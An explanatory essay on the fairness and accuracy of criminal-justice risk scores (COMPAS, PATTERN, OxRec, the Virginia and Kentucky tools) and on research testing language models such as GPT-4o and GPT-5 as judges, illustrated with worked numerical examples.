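Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and cover only crimes that police knew about. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Some agencies may also leave out incidents that led to no arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each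 crime, the size and even the direction of the link between race and arrest depended on which incidents they examined, so no single correction for race would work everywhere.

The choice of label can also determine whether an audit finds a disparity. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a study of COMPAS, found that among defendants rated low risk, the share rearrested was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. It found no racial difference in the share who returned to custody. The extra arrests may have been for minor matters, or for offences that courts treated more leniently.

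### The same record with a different history

Most scores also use a defendant's earlier arrests as an input. Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 occasional offenders and 500 frequent offenders. Each occasional offender has committed one past offence and has a 20% chance of committing another, while each frequent offender has committed three and has a 60% chance. Police again make an arrest for half of the offences in A and a quarter of those in B.

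| People with exactly one past arrest | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional offenders | 250 | 125 |
| Frequent offenders | 188 | 211 |
| Total | 438 | 336 |
| Share who will offend again | 37% | 45% |

A single arrest indicates a higher risk in B, where police catch fewer offences and a person with one arrest has probably committed more. A score that ignores the group gives all 774 people the average risk of 41%, so a court with a threshold of 40% detains them all. A score that used the group would give the 438 people in A a risk of 37%, and the court would release them. Leaving the group out makes the predictions less accurate and harms A, the heavily policed group. COMPAS likewise overstated the risk of women in Broward County because it ignored their sex.

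Other inputs can have the same fault. If employers turn away qualified Black applicants, unemployment is weaker evidence about a Black defendant's reliability than about a white defendant's.

Adding race to the score helps only if the label is sound, and can make things worse if it is not. In this example, 37% of the people in A with one past arrest will offend and police will catch half of them, so 19% will be rearrested. In B, 45% will offend and police will catch a quarter of them, so 11% will be rearrested. If developers train the score on rearrest and include the group, it will rate people in A as riskier, although they are less likely to offend.

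Deleting race from the data may change little. In a segregated city, a person's address often indicates their race, and a score that uses enough such facts will produce nearly the same results as one that uses race directly.

### Outcomes only for people whom judges release

A bail court never finds out what the people it detained would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, describes this problem. *Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for people who were treated one way, such as those who were released.

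Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical on paper. The judge notices that 500 of them have come to court with relatives who promise to supervise them. She releases these defendants, and 10% offend. She detains the other 500, of whom 40% would have offended. Developers who train a score on her cases see only the people she released, so the score gives all 1,000 a risk of 10%. If a court follows the score and releases everyone, 250 of them will offend rather than the 100 it expects.

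The same gap distorts comparisons between the judge and the score. She jailed 500 people whose risk the score put at only 10%, which looks like a serious mistake. But there is no record of what those people would have done if released, so no one can check whether she or the score was right.

### Predictions that send police back to the same places

Predictive policing programs use past records to forecast where crime will happen. If police patrol the places a program picks, they find more crime there, and the new records make the program more likely to pick those places again. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in 2016 by running the algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used program, on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police mainly to neighbourhoods with many Black residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the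 city. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites their work as an example of data that grow more biased each time police act on them.

Lum and Isaac's study was a simulation, and drug crime is an extreme case because police mostly discover it themselves. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts, regardless of where police patrol.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses a mathematical model to show why the loop occurs. A simplified version has two districts. Each day, a police department picks one past crime record at random and patrols the district it came from. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds a record for that district.

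Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the first has 60 of the 100 records because police used to patrol it more. If the department assigns patrols in proportion to records, the first district will get about 60% of the patrols and therefore about 60% of the new records, so on average the imbalance will persist. If the department instead sent every patrol to the district with the most records, the second district would stop getting patrols.

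Now suppose the districts start with 50 records each, and a patrol in the first finds crime twice as often. The first district's fair share of patrols might be two-thirds, but its share of the records keeps growing towards 100%. Ignoring chance variation, it reaches 90% when the department has about 4,500 records. If a patrol in the first district finds crime only 20% more often, reaching 90% takes about 30 million records. The loop exists in both cases, but in the second it is far too slow to matter. The link Ensign and colleagues establish between the size of the problem and the difference in crime rates is therefore important for anyone applying the model to a real city.

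Their remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more often police visit the place where they found it. In the example, this means comparing crimes found per patrol, which shows the true two-to-one ratio. They also found that including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but does not remove it without a correction. Their simplified model leaves out other effects, such as offenders moving away from heavily patrolled streets.

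People in heavily patrolled districts are arrested more often for the same behaviour. Those arrests later raise their risk scores, which can affect decisions in court.

### When a biased judge makes the score more lenient

People often sum up these problems as "bias in, bias out", also the title of a *Yale Law Journal* article by Sandra Mayson. But Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that training data shaped by bias against a group can lead an algorithm to favor that group.

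Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches. Officers learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search them. A biased officer searches white pedestrians only when they look very suspicious, but searches Black pedestrians on much weaker grounds. The records then contain many Black pedestrians who had no contraband. An algorithm trained on these searches learns that Black pedestrians are less likely to be carrying any, and the more biased the officers were, the fewer Black pedestrians it recommends searching. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

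They show that the same thing happens when a biased decision produces fewer outcomes, as when a manager hires only exceptional Black applicants. The same applies to bail. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants look identical on paper, but in court the judge can tell that 400 have a 10% risk of offending, 400 have a 30% risk and 200 have a 50% risk. An even-handed judge detains anyone whose risk is above 40%, while a biased judge detains Black defendants whose risk is above 20%. The table shows the risk that a score would assign to these defendants after training on each judge's cases.

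| What developers train the score to predict | Even-handed judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offending, among released defendants | 20% | 10% |
| The judge's decision to detain | 20% | 60% |
| Offending, counting every detainee as an offender | 36% | 64% |

The true average is 26%. In the first row, the biased judge releases only the safest Black defendants, so the score rates Black defendants as safe. In the other two rows, her bias changes the label, and the score reproduces that bias. Developers who describe all three as "predicting risk from past cases" could get opposite results from the same files.

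Reversal depends on several conditions. The developers must train the score only on people whose outcomes they know and measure those outcomes without bias. The judge must know something relevant that isn't in the data. Her bias must also consist of applying a stricter threshold to one group, with otherwise sound estimates of risk. Random errors in her estimates don't undo the reversal if they follow a fairly ordinary pattern, but stereotypes that distort the estimates might. The score must also use race or facts that reveal it. Rambachan and Roth show that otherwise the effect can go either way.

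The researchers illustrated the result with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They hid the officer's stated reason for each stop from the algorithm, then deleted searches from the data to simulate different levels of bias. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on contraband found in searches put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models trained on the decision to search, or on a label that counted everyone unsearched as carrying no contraband, put more of them there. Because the researchers created the selection themselves, the exercise shows that reversal can happen with realistic data, but not whether New York's officers caused it.

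A reversed bias is still an error, because a court that relied on the 10% figure would release 200 people who each have a 50% risk. Courts also rarely meet the condition that outcomes be unbiased, because they use arrests to measure outcomes. If police arrest Black people more readily for minor offences, the arrest label raises their scores while a biased judge's selection lowers them, and nobody can tell from the slogan which effect is larger.

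This result does not refute Mayson's argument that in an unequal society, any method of prediction will carry past inequality into the future, even when the data are accurate. If poverty and discrimination have made one group more likely to offend, an accurate score will reflect that difference, and bias reversal will not change it.

### What each repair has to assume

The most direct fix is a better label. In the first example, dividing each group's score by its arrest rate would give the correct 20% for both (10%/0.5 and 5%/0.25). But developers would have to know the arrest rates. If police actually caught 40% of group B's offences, the group's true offending rate would be 12.5%, and the "corrected" score of 20% would be far too high. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the national data they used can't be used to make this correction, because the data leave out unreported crimes and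 don't show which incidents involved the same offender. Surveys that ask people about their own offences don't depend on police data, but researchers have mostly surveyed young people in a few places.

*Reweighting* tries to correct for selective labels by giving more weight to released people who resemble those in jail. If a judge released 20 out of 100 defendants with a certain kind of record, each of the 20 counts five times. This assumes that the released and detained defendants with that record were equally risky. In the bail example, all 1,000 defendants have the same record, so reweighting the biased judge's cases still gives 10%. The method fails when judges act on information that isn't in the file, which causes most of the selective-labels problem. It also fails when judges never release anyone with a particular record, because there are no outcomes to reweight.

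Developers could instead fit a separate model to each group, so that a past arrest can count for more in one than in another. This would require enough people in every group, legal permission, and labels that are equally reliable for each group. If police catch offences at different rates, separate models will reproduce that difference as a false difference in risk, as the 19% and 11% figures showed.

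Another method relies on some courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used it in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021). Suppose four judges see similar groups of Black defendants and release different shares of them.

| Share of defendants the judge releases | Share of those released who offend |
|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
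| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 20% |

If the pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see 22% of them offend. This estimates the average risk across the whole group, including people whom no judge released. A similar calculation estimates how often an algorithm recommends release for people who would offend and for people who would not. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method to New York City bail cases and found that an algorithm that did not use race still recommended release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

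The estimate requires that cases reach judges at random, and that a judge affects the outcome only by releasing or detaining the defendant. A judge who also orders drug treatment would break the second condition. The pattern must also continue beyond the most lenient judge, which is a safer assumption if she releases 95% of defendants than if she releases 60%. The method fills in missing outcomes but doesn't make the outcome measure more accurate, so if the outcome is arrest, the 22% is an arrest rate.

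Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to test a score without extrapolating from released people to detained ones. They took the people released by the most lenient judges and used the score to choose which of them to detain, until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They then compared how many of the remaining people offended with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. This method relies on cases being randomly assigned to judges, and it can test only policies stricter than the most lenient judges.

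### What audits of PATTERN and OxRec found

PATTERN, the risk score that US federal prisons use, has had both ordinary mistakes and racial differences in its predictions. According to the NCJA, an association for criminal justice agencies, the public broadcaster NPR uncovered errors in 2022 that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. The Justice Department promised a new version, which it said would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues".

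The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, reviews PATTERN regularly and has reported that its scores predict reoffending well for every racial group. But some versions that predict any new offence overestimated the risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. Some versions that predict violent offences underestimated the risk for Black prisoners and Native American men, relative to white prisoners. Lowering every Black prisoner's score would therefore improve predictions of any new offence but worsen predictions of violent offences.

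These reviews compare PATTERN's predictions with recorded reoffending, so they can't detect faults in the records. If police catch a smaller share of violent crimes by Black offenders, as in the 16 states that Fogliato and colleagues studied, the true underprediction could be larger than the reviews suggest. The agency has considered changing the definition of reoffending, the inputs and the model. Its fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), adds information on individual items by race and ethnic group, which could help researchers find inputs that mean different things for different people.

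The Dutch probation service uses OxRec when it advises prosecutors and judges, applying it more than 43,500 times a year. The Dutch justice inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) found that the service had never calculated the score correctly since introducing it in 2018. Its software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who had not been in prison, and gave drug problems too little weight.

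The inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the faulty version and a correct one. For general reoffending, the faulty version put 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category, about two-thirds of them too low. For violent reoffending, the share was about 6%. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives a figure of about a quarter of recommendations. These figures are not counts of real cases, because some combinations of answers are much more common than others. The inspectorate also did not examine how the errors had affected advice or sentences.

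OxRec also shows how the meaning of inputs can change between countries. Its developers fitted it to people imprisoned in Sweden between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch probation officers also use it for suspects who have not been convicted. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, volunteering and caring for children count too. Eleven of the 13 inputs are defined differently in the two countries. OxRec's ability to separate reoffenders from others fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To correct overprediction, its developers lowered everyone's score in the same way, which left the Swedish weights unchanged.

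The Dutch service removed migration background as an input because using it would have broken the constitutional ban on discrimination. It gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. For severe mental illness, it instead scored everyone as if they had none, so people with psychosis get scores that are too low.

The inspectorate says the service should have retrained the score without these inputs. Retraining would probably improve the predictions, but it could also make the score discriminate more than it does now. Neighbourhood and income remain in OxRec, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both as likely proxies for race or nationality. The developers fitted the present weights for both with migration background in the formula. If the service retrains the score without migration background, neighbourhood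 and income could take over some of its effect.

Removing the neighbourhood input might not make the score much worse. The probation service has said that this input changes the predicted risk by an average of 0–2%, and the inspectorate reasons that an input with so little effect is unlikely to improve the score much. Nobody has tested what removing income would do. In answers to the lower house of parliament, the government said that using the two inputs could be justified under strict conditions, and that the probation service was investigating whether parts of OxRec discriminate (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

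## Do judges decide more fairly with a risk score?

A flawed risk score could still make courts fairer if judges decide even worse without one. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that they do, by comparing New York City judges' bail decisions with those an algorithm would have made. Courts that have given judges scores have mostly not seen the gains this comparison suggested.

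### What the New York simulation promised

The researchers used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on the outcomes of released defendants, giving it their age, current charges and criminal record but not their race. They then worked out what would have happened if the city had jailed people strictly in order of predicted risk.

If the city had jailed the same number of people but used the algorithm to choose them, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. If it had instead used the algorithm to keep crime at the same level, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. At that rate, a court that jails 260 of every 1,000 defendants would jail about 150. "Crime" in these figures mainly means missing a court date, though violent crime fell too. With the added requirement of equal release rates for every race, crime would still have fallen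 by about 23%.

The researchers dealt with selective labels by using the test that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe, in which the algorithm chooses whom to jail from among people released by lenient judges. The citywide figures also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to infer how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. They concluded that the gains were probably large even allowing for mistakes in this inference.

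Ashesh Rambachan, one of the two economists who described bias reversal, later estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This more cautious claim leaves open whether the other judges predicted well or had other priorities.

These studies show what an algorithm might do in a judge's place, but judges nearly always keep the final decision, as *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) points out. The effect of a score therefore depends on how judges use it.

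### Virginia's judges and the low-risk box

Virginia's courts began using a risk score statewide in July 2002 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The score covers people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny offences whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points on a worksheet. If the total is below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation, but the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

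Stevenson and Doleac first compared otherwise very similar people whose scores fell just below or just above the cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be sentenced to time behind bars, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The box clearly influenced judges, but they followed its recommendation in only 44% of cases.

The two economists estimated the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for eligible defendants with changes for everyone else. Total incarceration did not fall. Judges had become more lenient towards defendants with a ticked box and harsher towards those without one, although the policy called only for leniency. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

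Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that moving prison places from low-risk to high-risk people reduced reoffending, although one would expect it to. In their main comparison, the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. New charges over five or seven years fell slightly, but sentences in that sample may also have grown longer, which would prevent some crime whatever the quality of the predictions. In the version published in 2024, they likewise report no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

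One explanation is that judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous stays in adult custody. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and arguably less to blame. The judges in Virginia were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare a defendant under 23 from custody than an older one with the same score and guideline sentence.

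Bail judges are supposed to consider only risk, but they may also dislike jailing teenagers. Avoiding that is an omitted payoff, a goal other than the outcome being predicted. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the New York simulation counted the resulting leniency as bad prediction and so overstated judges' errors.

The table compares the changes after Virginia adopted the score with a simulation in which judges always followed its recommendations.

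| | Change after adoption | Change if judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Incarceration of under-23s, relative to older defendants | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length for under-23s, relative to older defendants | +12% | About +50% |
| Incarceration of Black defendants, relative to white defendants | No detectable change | +3.7 percentage points |

The score rated Black and white defendants differently, even though it had no detectable effect on the racial gap in sentences. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to receive a low-risk rating than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence, partly because the score counts employment and marital status. But judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the score was introduced, so its unequal ratings did not clearly widen the gap. Stevenson and Doleac's estimate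 is also too imprecise to rule out a 12% rise in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

Among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off, the racial gap did widen, with Black defendants' sentences rising by about 17% relative to white defendants'. The result suggests that heavier use of the score could widen the gap, but those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so it doesn't show that this would happen everywhere.

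Judges soon relied less on the score. The jump in sentences at the cut-off had shrunk by the second and third years, and the share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge said elsewhere, "I also don't go to psychics." *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, also found that judges' use of risk assessment varied greatly and their opinions of it were divided.

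### Does following the advice reduce crime?

Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist at Tulane University, reached a more hopeful conclusion from over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that the score's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Judges tend to sentence women more leniently than men, and the recommendations also narrowed that gap.

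Those figures are compatible with the finding that total incarceration stayed the same. They describe people who received a favourable recommendation, and part of the harm may have fallen on people who didn't.

Ho also found that judges declined the recommended alternative more often for Black defendants. Black defendants were 6% less likely to receive one than similar white defendants, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Stevenson and Doleac instead found a racial difference among defendants with scores above the cut-off, where judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants. The difference among low-risk defendants was too small to distinguish from chance. In both studies, white defendants benefited more from judges' freedom to depart from the score.

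Ho concludes that following the advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending, but the claim about reoffending is much less secure. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative to jail, compared with 25.71% when the judge jailed them despite one. Judges chose whom to jail, however, and they may have chosen people who were riskier in ways the score did not measure.

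Suppose 1,000 offenders receive a favourable recommendation. Of these, 780 have a 14% chance of reoffending. The other 220 have a 30% chance, because of something the judge learns in court that isn't on the worksheet. The judge jails all 220, along with 80 of the 780.

| | Offenders | Expected to reoffend | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge follows the recommendation | 700 | 98 | 14% |
| Judge jails despite the recommendation | 300 | 77 | 26% |

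In this example, jail changes nobody's behaviour, so the same number of people would have reoffended if the judge had followed every recommendation. Yet the gap is the same as the one Ho found.

Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cut-off helps to test whether jail caused the gap. People just above the cut-off were more likely to go to jail, but they were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven. Some of this difference arises because people in prison can't commit crimes outside it. Still, if jail made people much more dangerous afterwards, the difference should have reversed over seven years. The finding is not conclusive, because it applies only to people near the cut-off and is not statistically significant when the outcome is a new conviction instead of a charge.

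The other explanation, that judges spotted extra risk, has only indirect support. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score from the case records, and it did not predict which low-risk defendants judges would jail. If judges were responding to real signs of danger, perhaps a defendant's behaviour in court, those signs were not in the records. We can't tell from Ho's two percentages whether judges noticed such signs.

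### Kentucky and the effect of a recommendation

Starting in 2011, Kentucky required bail judges to consider a risk score, partly to release more people. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Racial disparities grew, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes to judges ignoring recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. Stevenson and Doleac instead stress that some parts of the state used the score more than others.

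An invented example shows how regional differences alone could have this effect. Two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants and release half of each racial group. The first county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the second has 400 white and 600 Black defendants. Both counties then introduce a risk score. Judges in the first county follow it and release 70% of each group, while judges in the second ignore it and still release half. Across both counties, the release rate rises to 64% for white defendants but only 53% for Black defendants, although no judge treats the two races differently. Better training for the judges who ignore the score would help close such a gap, but would do little about judges who override the score selectively.

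Courts usually introduce risk predictions and recommendations together, but Albright (2024) used Kentucky's records from 2011 to 2013 to separate their effects. Judges there already had risk predictions when the state began adding explicit recommendations in some cases. Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Since the predictions were already available, the recommendation itself must have affected judges.

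Albright suggests that an official recommendation to release protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can say that the official advice was to release. Judges don't face the same blame for jailing someone who would have been harmless, because nobody can see that mistake.

Evidence from Virginia's separate score for sex offenders supports the same conclusion. Its recommendations could only raise the top of the guideline range, and defendants just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state introduced the score. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend. The fall is less likely to have come from judges learning that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because the score only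 ranked offenders against each other and gave no probabilities.

A low score can correct excessive caution by protecting judges from blame when they release someone. A high score could encourage caution, because critics could later cite it as a written warning that the judge ignored. A score may therefore change how often judges make each kind of mistake, even if they learn nothing from it about the defendant.

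### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Studies like these depend on finding comparable cases after the event. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues avoided this in Dane County, Wisconsin, by deciding at random whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail score that many American courts use. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), they report that showing the score had little overall effect on bail decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Seeing the score may have made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, which would widen the gap between the sexes. Racial differences stayed about the same.

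*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same trial to compare the accuracy of decisions made with and without the PSA. The PSA did not improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and automatically following its recommendations would have been less accurate than leaving those decisions to the judge. The trial covered only one county, so its results may not hold in every court, but it is the most direct evidence available on whether judges decide better with a score.

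### Which overrides improve decisions?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted a risk score early. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. On this test, a judge who overrides the score does worse than the algorithm only if she chooses the wrong people to release, not because she releases more people.

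About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised pretrial misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges could have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

This study and the Wisconsin one test different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and her co-authors hold the release rate fixed, so only the choice of whom to release matters. The Wisconsin analysis evaluates the PSA's recommendations as they stand, including how many people would face cash bail. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does even if the threshold for recommending cash bail is badly chosen.

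The good and bad judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the score about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used *private information*, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

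The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups did not differ in experience or political affiliation, so a court would struggle to identify the better judges in advance.

Human review can reduce bias in some settings. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Pennsylvania agency whose staff use an algorithm to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The staff's decisions narrowed the gap between Black and white families that the algorithm alone would have produced. Like the better bail judges, the staff may have had relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

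But a reviewer who sees only the score does not have that advantage. Dutch probation staff worked for years with OxRec scores that their software was miscalculating, and case-by-case review did not correct the formulas. Testing the software is an easier way to find such mistakes than asking officials whether each result seems plausible.

### What would happen if the advice became binding?

If judges had to follow the risk score, they could not override it more often for one race than another, but the racial gap in incarceration might not close. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation of full compliance, nobody below Virginia's cut-off goes to jail, and people above it with the same score and guideline sentence receive the same punishment. Black defendants' incarceration rate still rises relative to white defendants', because Black defendants are less likely to be rated low-risk. The increase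 shrinks and becomes statistically insignificant if low-risk people who would otherwise go to prison serve six or twelve months in jail instead of going free. Any unfairness in the score matters more when a rule makes more of the punishment depend on one cut-off.

The published version of the Virginia study estimates that if judges strictly followed the risk score, incarceration would fall overall but young people would receive longer sentences. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the state values mercy for the young, and a legislature that made the score binding would decide that for every judge.

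A state could make only one kind of rating binding. In Louisiana, an unfavourable TIGER rating binds the parole board, which prevents the sort of mercy that Virginia's judges showed to young defendants. The opposite rule would require judges to follow a low-risk recommendation but let them be lenient to anyone. Judges could then no longer refuse a low-risk Black defendant an alternative to incarceration while granting one to a similar white defendant. But they would also have to release people they had good private reasons to worry about. White defendants would gain more from the rule because they receive low-risk ratings more often.

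For bail, the mid-Atlantic results suggest that ending overrides would reduce misconduct on average but would also lose the good decisions of one judge in ten. A court could let only judges with a strong record override the score. But it would need years of outcomes from randomly assigned cases to identify those judges, and it would have to justify giving judges on the same bench different powers over defendants' liberty.

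If the score decided the sentence, some discretion would also move to other officials. In Virginia, only about 70% of apparently eligible defendants had a score. This is partly because of gaps in the data, but the state's sentencing commission says that officials are also less likely to complete the worksheet when a prosecutor has already agreed a fixed sentence in a plea deal. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that officials adjusted totals to push people across the cut-off while the score was advisory. A binding score would give prosecutors and defence lawyers a much stronger reason to bargain over the charges and facts that go into it.

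## How do language models decide when asked to act as judges?

A language model can produce a whole ruling, not just a risk score. Researchers have tested how well models do this, often with cases that human judges also decided, but they disagree about what a good ruling is. Some compared the models' rulings with the law, some with the sentences human judges gave, and some with the models' own rulings on the same case with one fact changed.

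### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The case, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes prosecution, had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point of law).

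GPT-4o followed precedent and almost entirely ignored the description of the defendant, as a judge who cared only about the law would. The federal judges were influenced much more by sympathy than by precedent.

GPT-4o's approach is an example of *formalism*, which means deciding by the letter of a legal rule, regardless of sympathy or the justice of the particular case. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) describes formalism in more detail, based on research on courts in Central and Eastern Europe. Formalist courts there rely heavily on the text of statutes, apply the most specific rule available instead of broader principles, and usually leave out considerations such as efficiency and justice.

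Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary written by the language model Claude at their request and lightly edited by them, reports that neither approach worked. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

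Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a question of *choice of law*, or which state's law governs a dispute that touches more than one. In the test case, a driver gives a friend a lift and injures the friend in an accident. The judge sits in one state and must decide which of two other states' laws applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might select the state where the accident happened, while a standard might select the state with the closest connection to the dispute. Law blogger Lawtee's account of the paper, *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, reports that GPT-5's decisions were 100% legally correct, compared with 52% for the judges.

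Tossing a coin to choose between the two states would be right half the time, but the judges weren't necessarily guessing. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the legally prescribed answer as an error, and they warn that a judge applying a standard may depart from that answer by using discretion the standard allows. Federal judges also have clerks to research technical questions like this one. Even so, the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is very large, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect record.

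*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and differed from human judgments. The accident case had an answer that a careful lawyer could work out, but many appeals don't. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) uses 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the judges disagreed. Because nobody can mark a model's ruling on such a case right or wrong, Suttle and Lillis have other models argue each side, some more skilfully than others, and measure how far the ruling depends on who argued. A good judge should be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the better advocate.

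### Is the more accurate judge the better one?

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o or GPT-5 is a better judge than the people it outscored. One reason is that law students also took part in the war crimes experiment and decided much as GPT-4o did. If experienced judges are better than students, this resemblance counts against the model. That premise is plausible, but experience can also teach judges bad habits, such as leniency toward people they like.

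Another reason is that a judge who departs from a rule can prevent an injustice that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee. Whether the federal judges were doing this depends on what made the defendant sympathetic to them. Remorse arguably bears on what a person deserves, but charm or a background like the judge's own does not. GPT-4o was right to ignore what moved the judges if it was something like charm, but missed something important if it was something like remorse. Posner and Saran say that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

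The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner gave three more reasons to doubt that models will replace judges. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Courts work within a complex structure of higher and lower courts and political pressures, which would be hard to reproduce. And models learn from published opinions, which give what he called the "official story" of how judges decide.

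The last point could explain the formalism. Judges who rule for a defendant out of sympathy seldom give that as their reason, and cite a statute or precedent instead. A model trained on their opinions would then learn much more about how judges justify decisions than about how they reach them. Posner said he wants a human to decide close cases that could go either way, so that people can argue about the decision.

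### Law or justice, depending on the instruction

A formalist model might still be useful to a court that could instruct it when to depart from a rule. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a just result, and compared the models' answers with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

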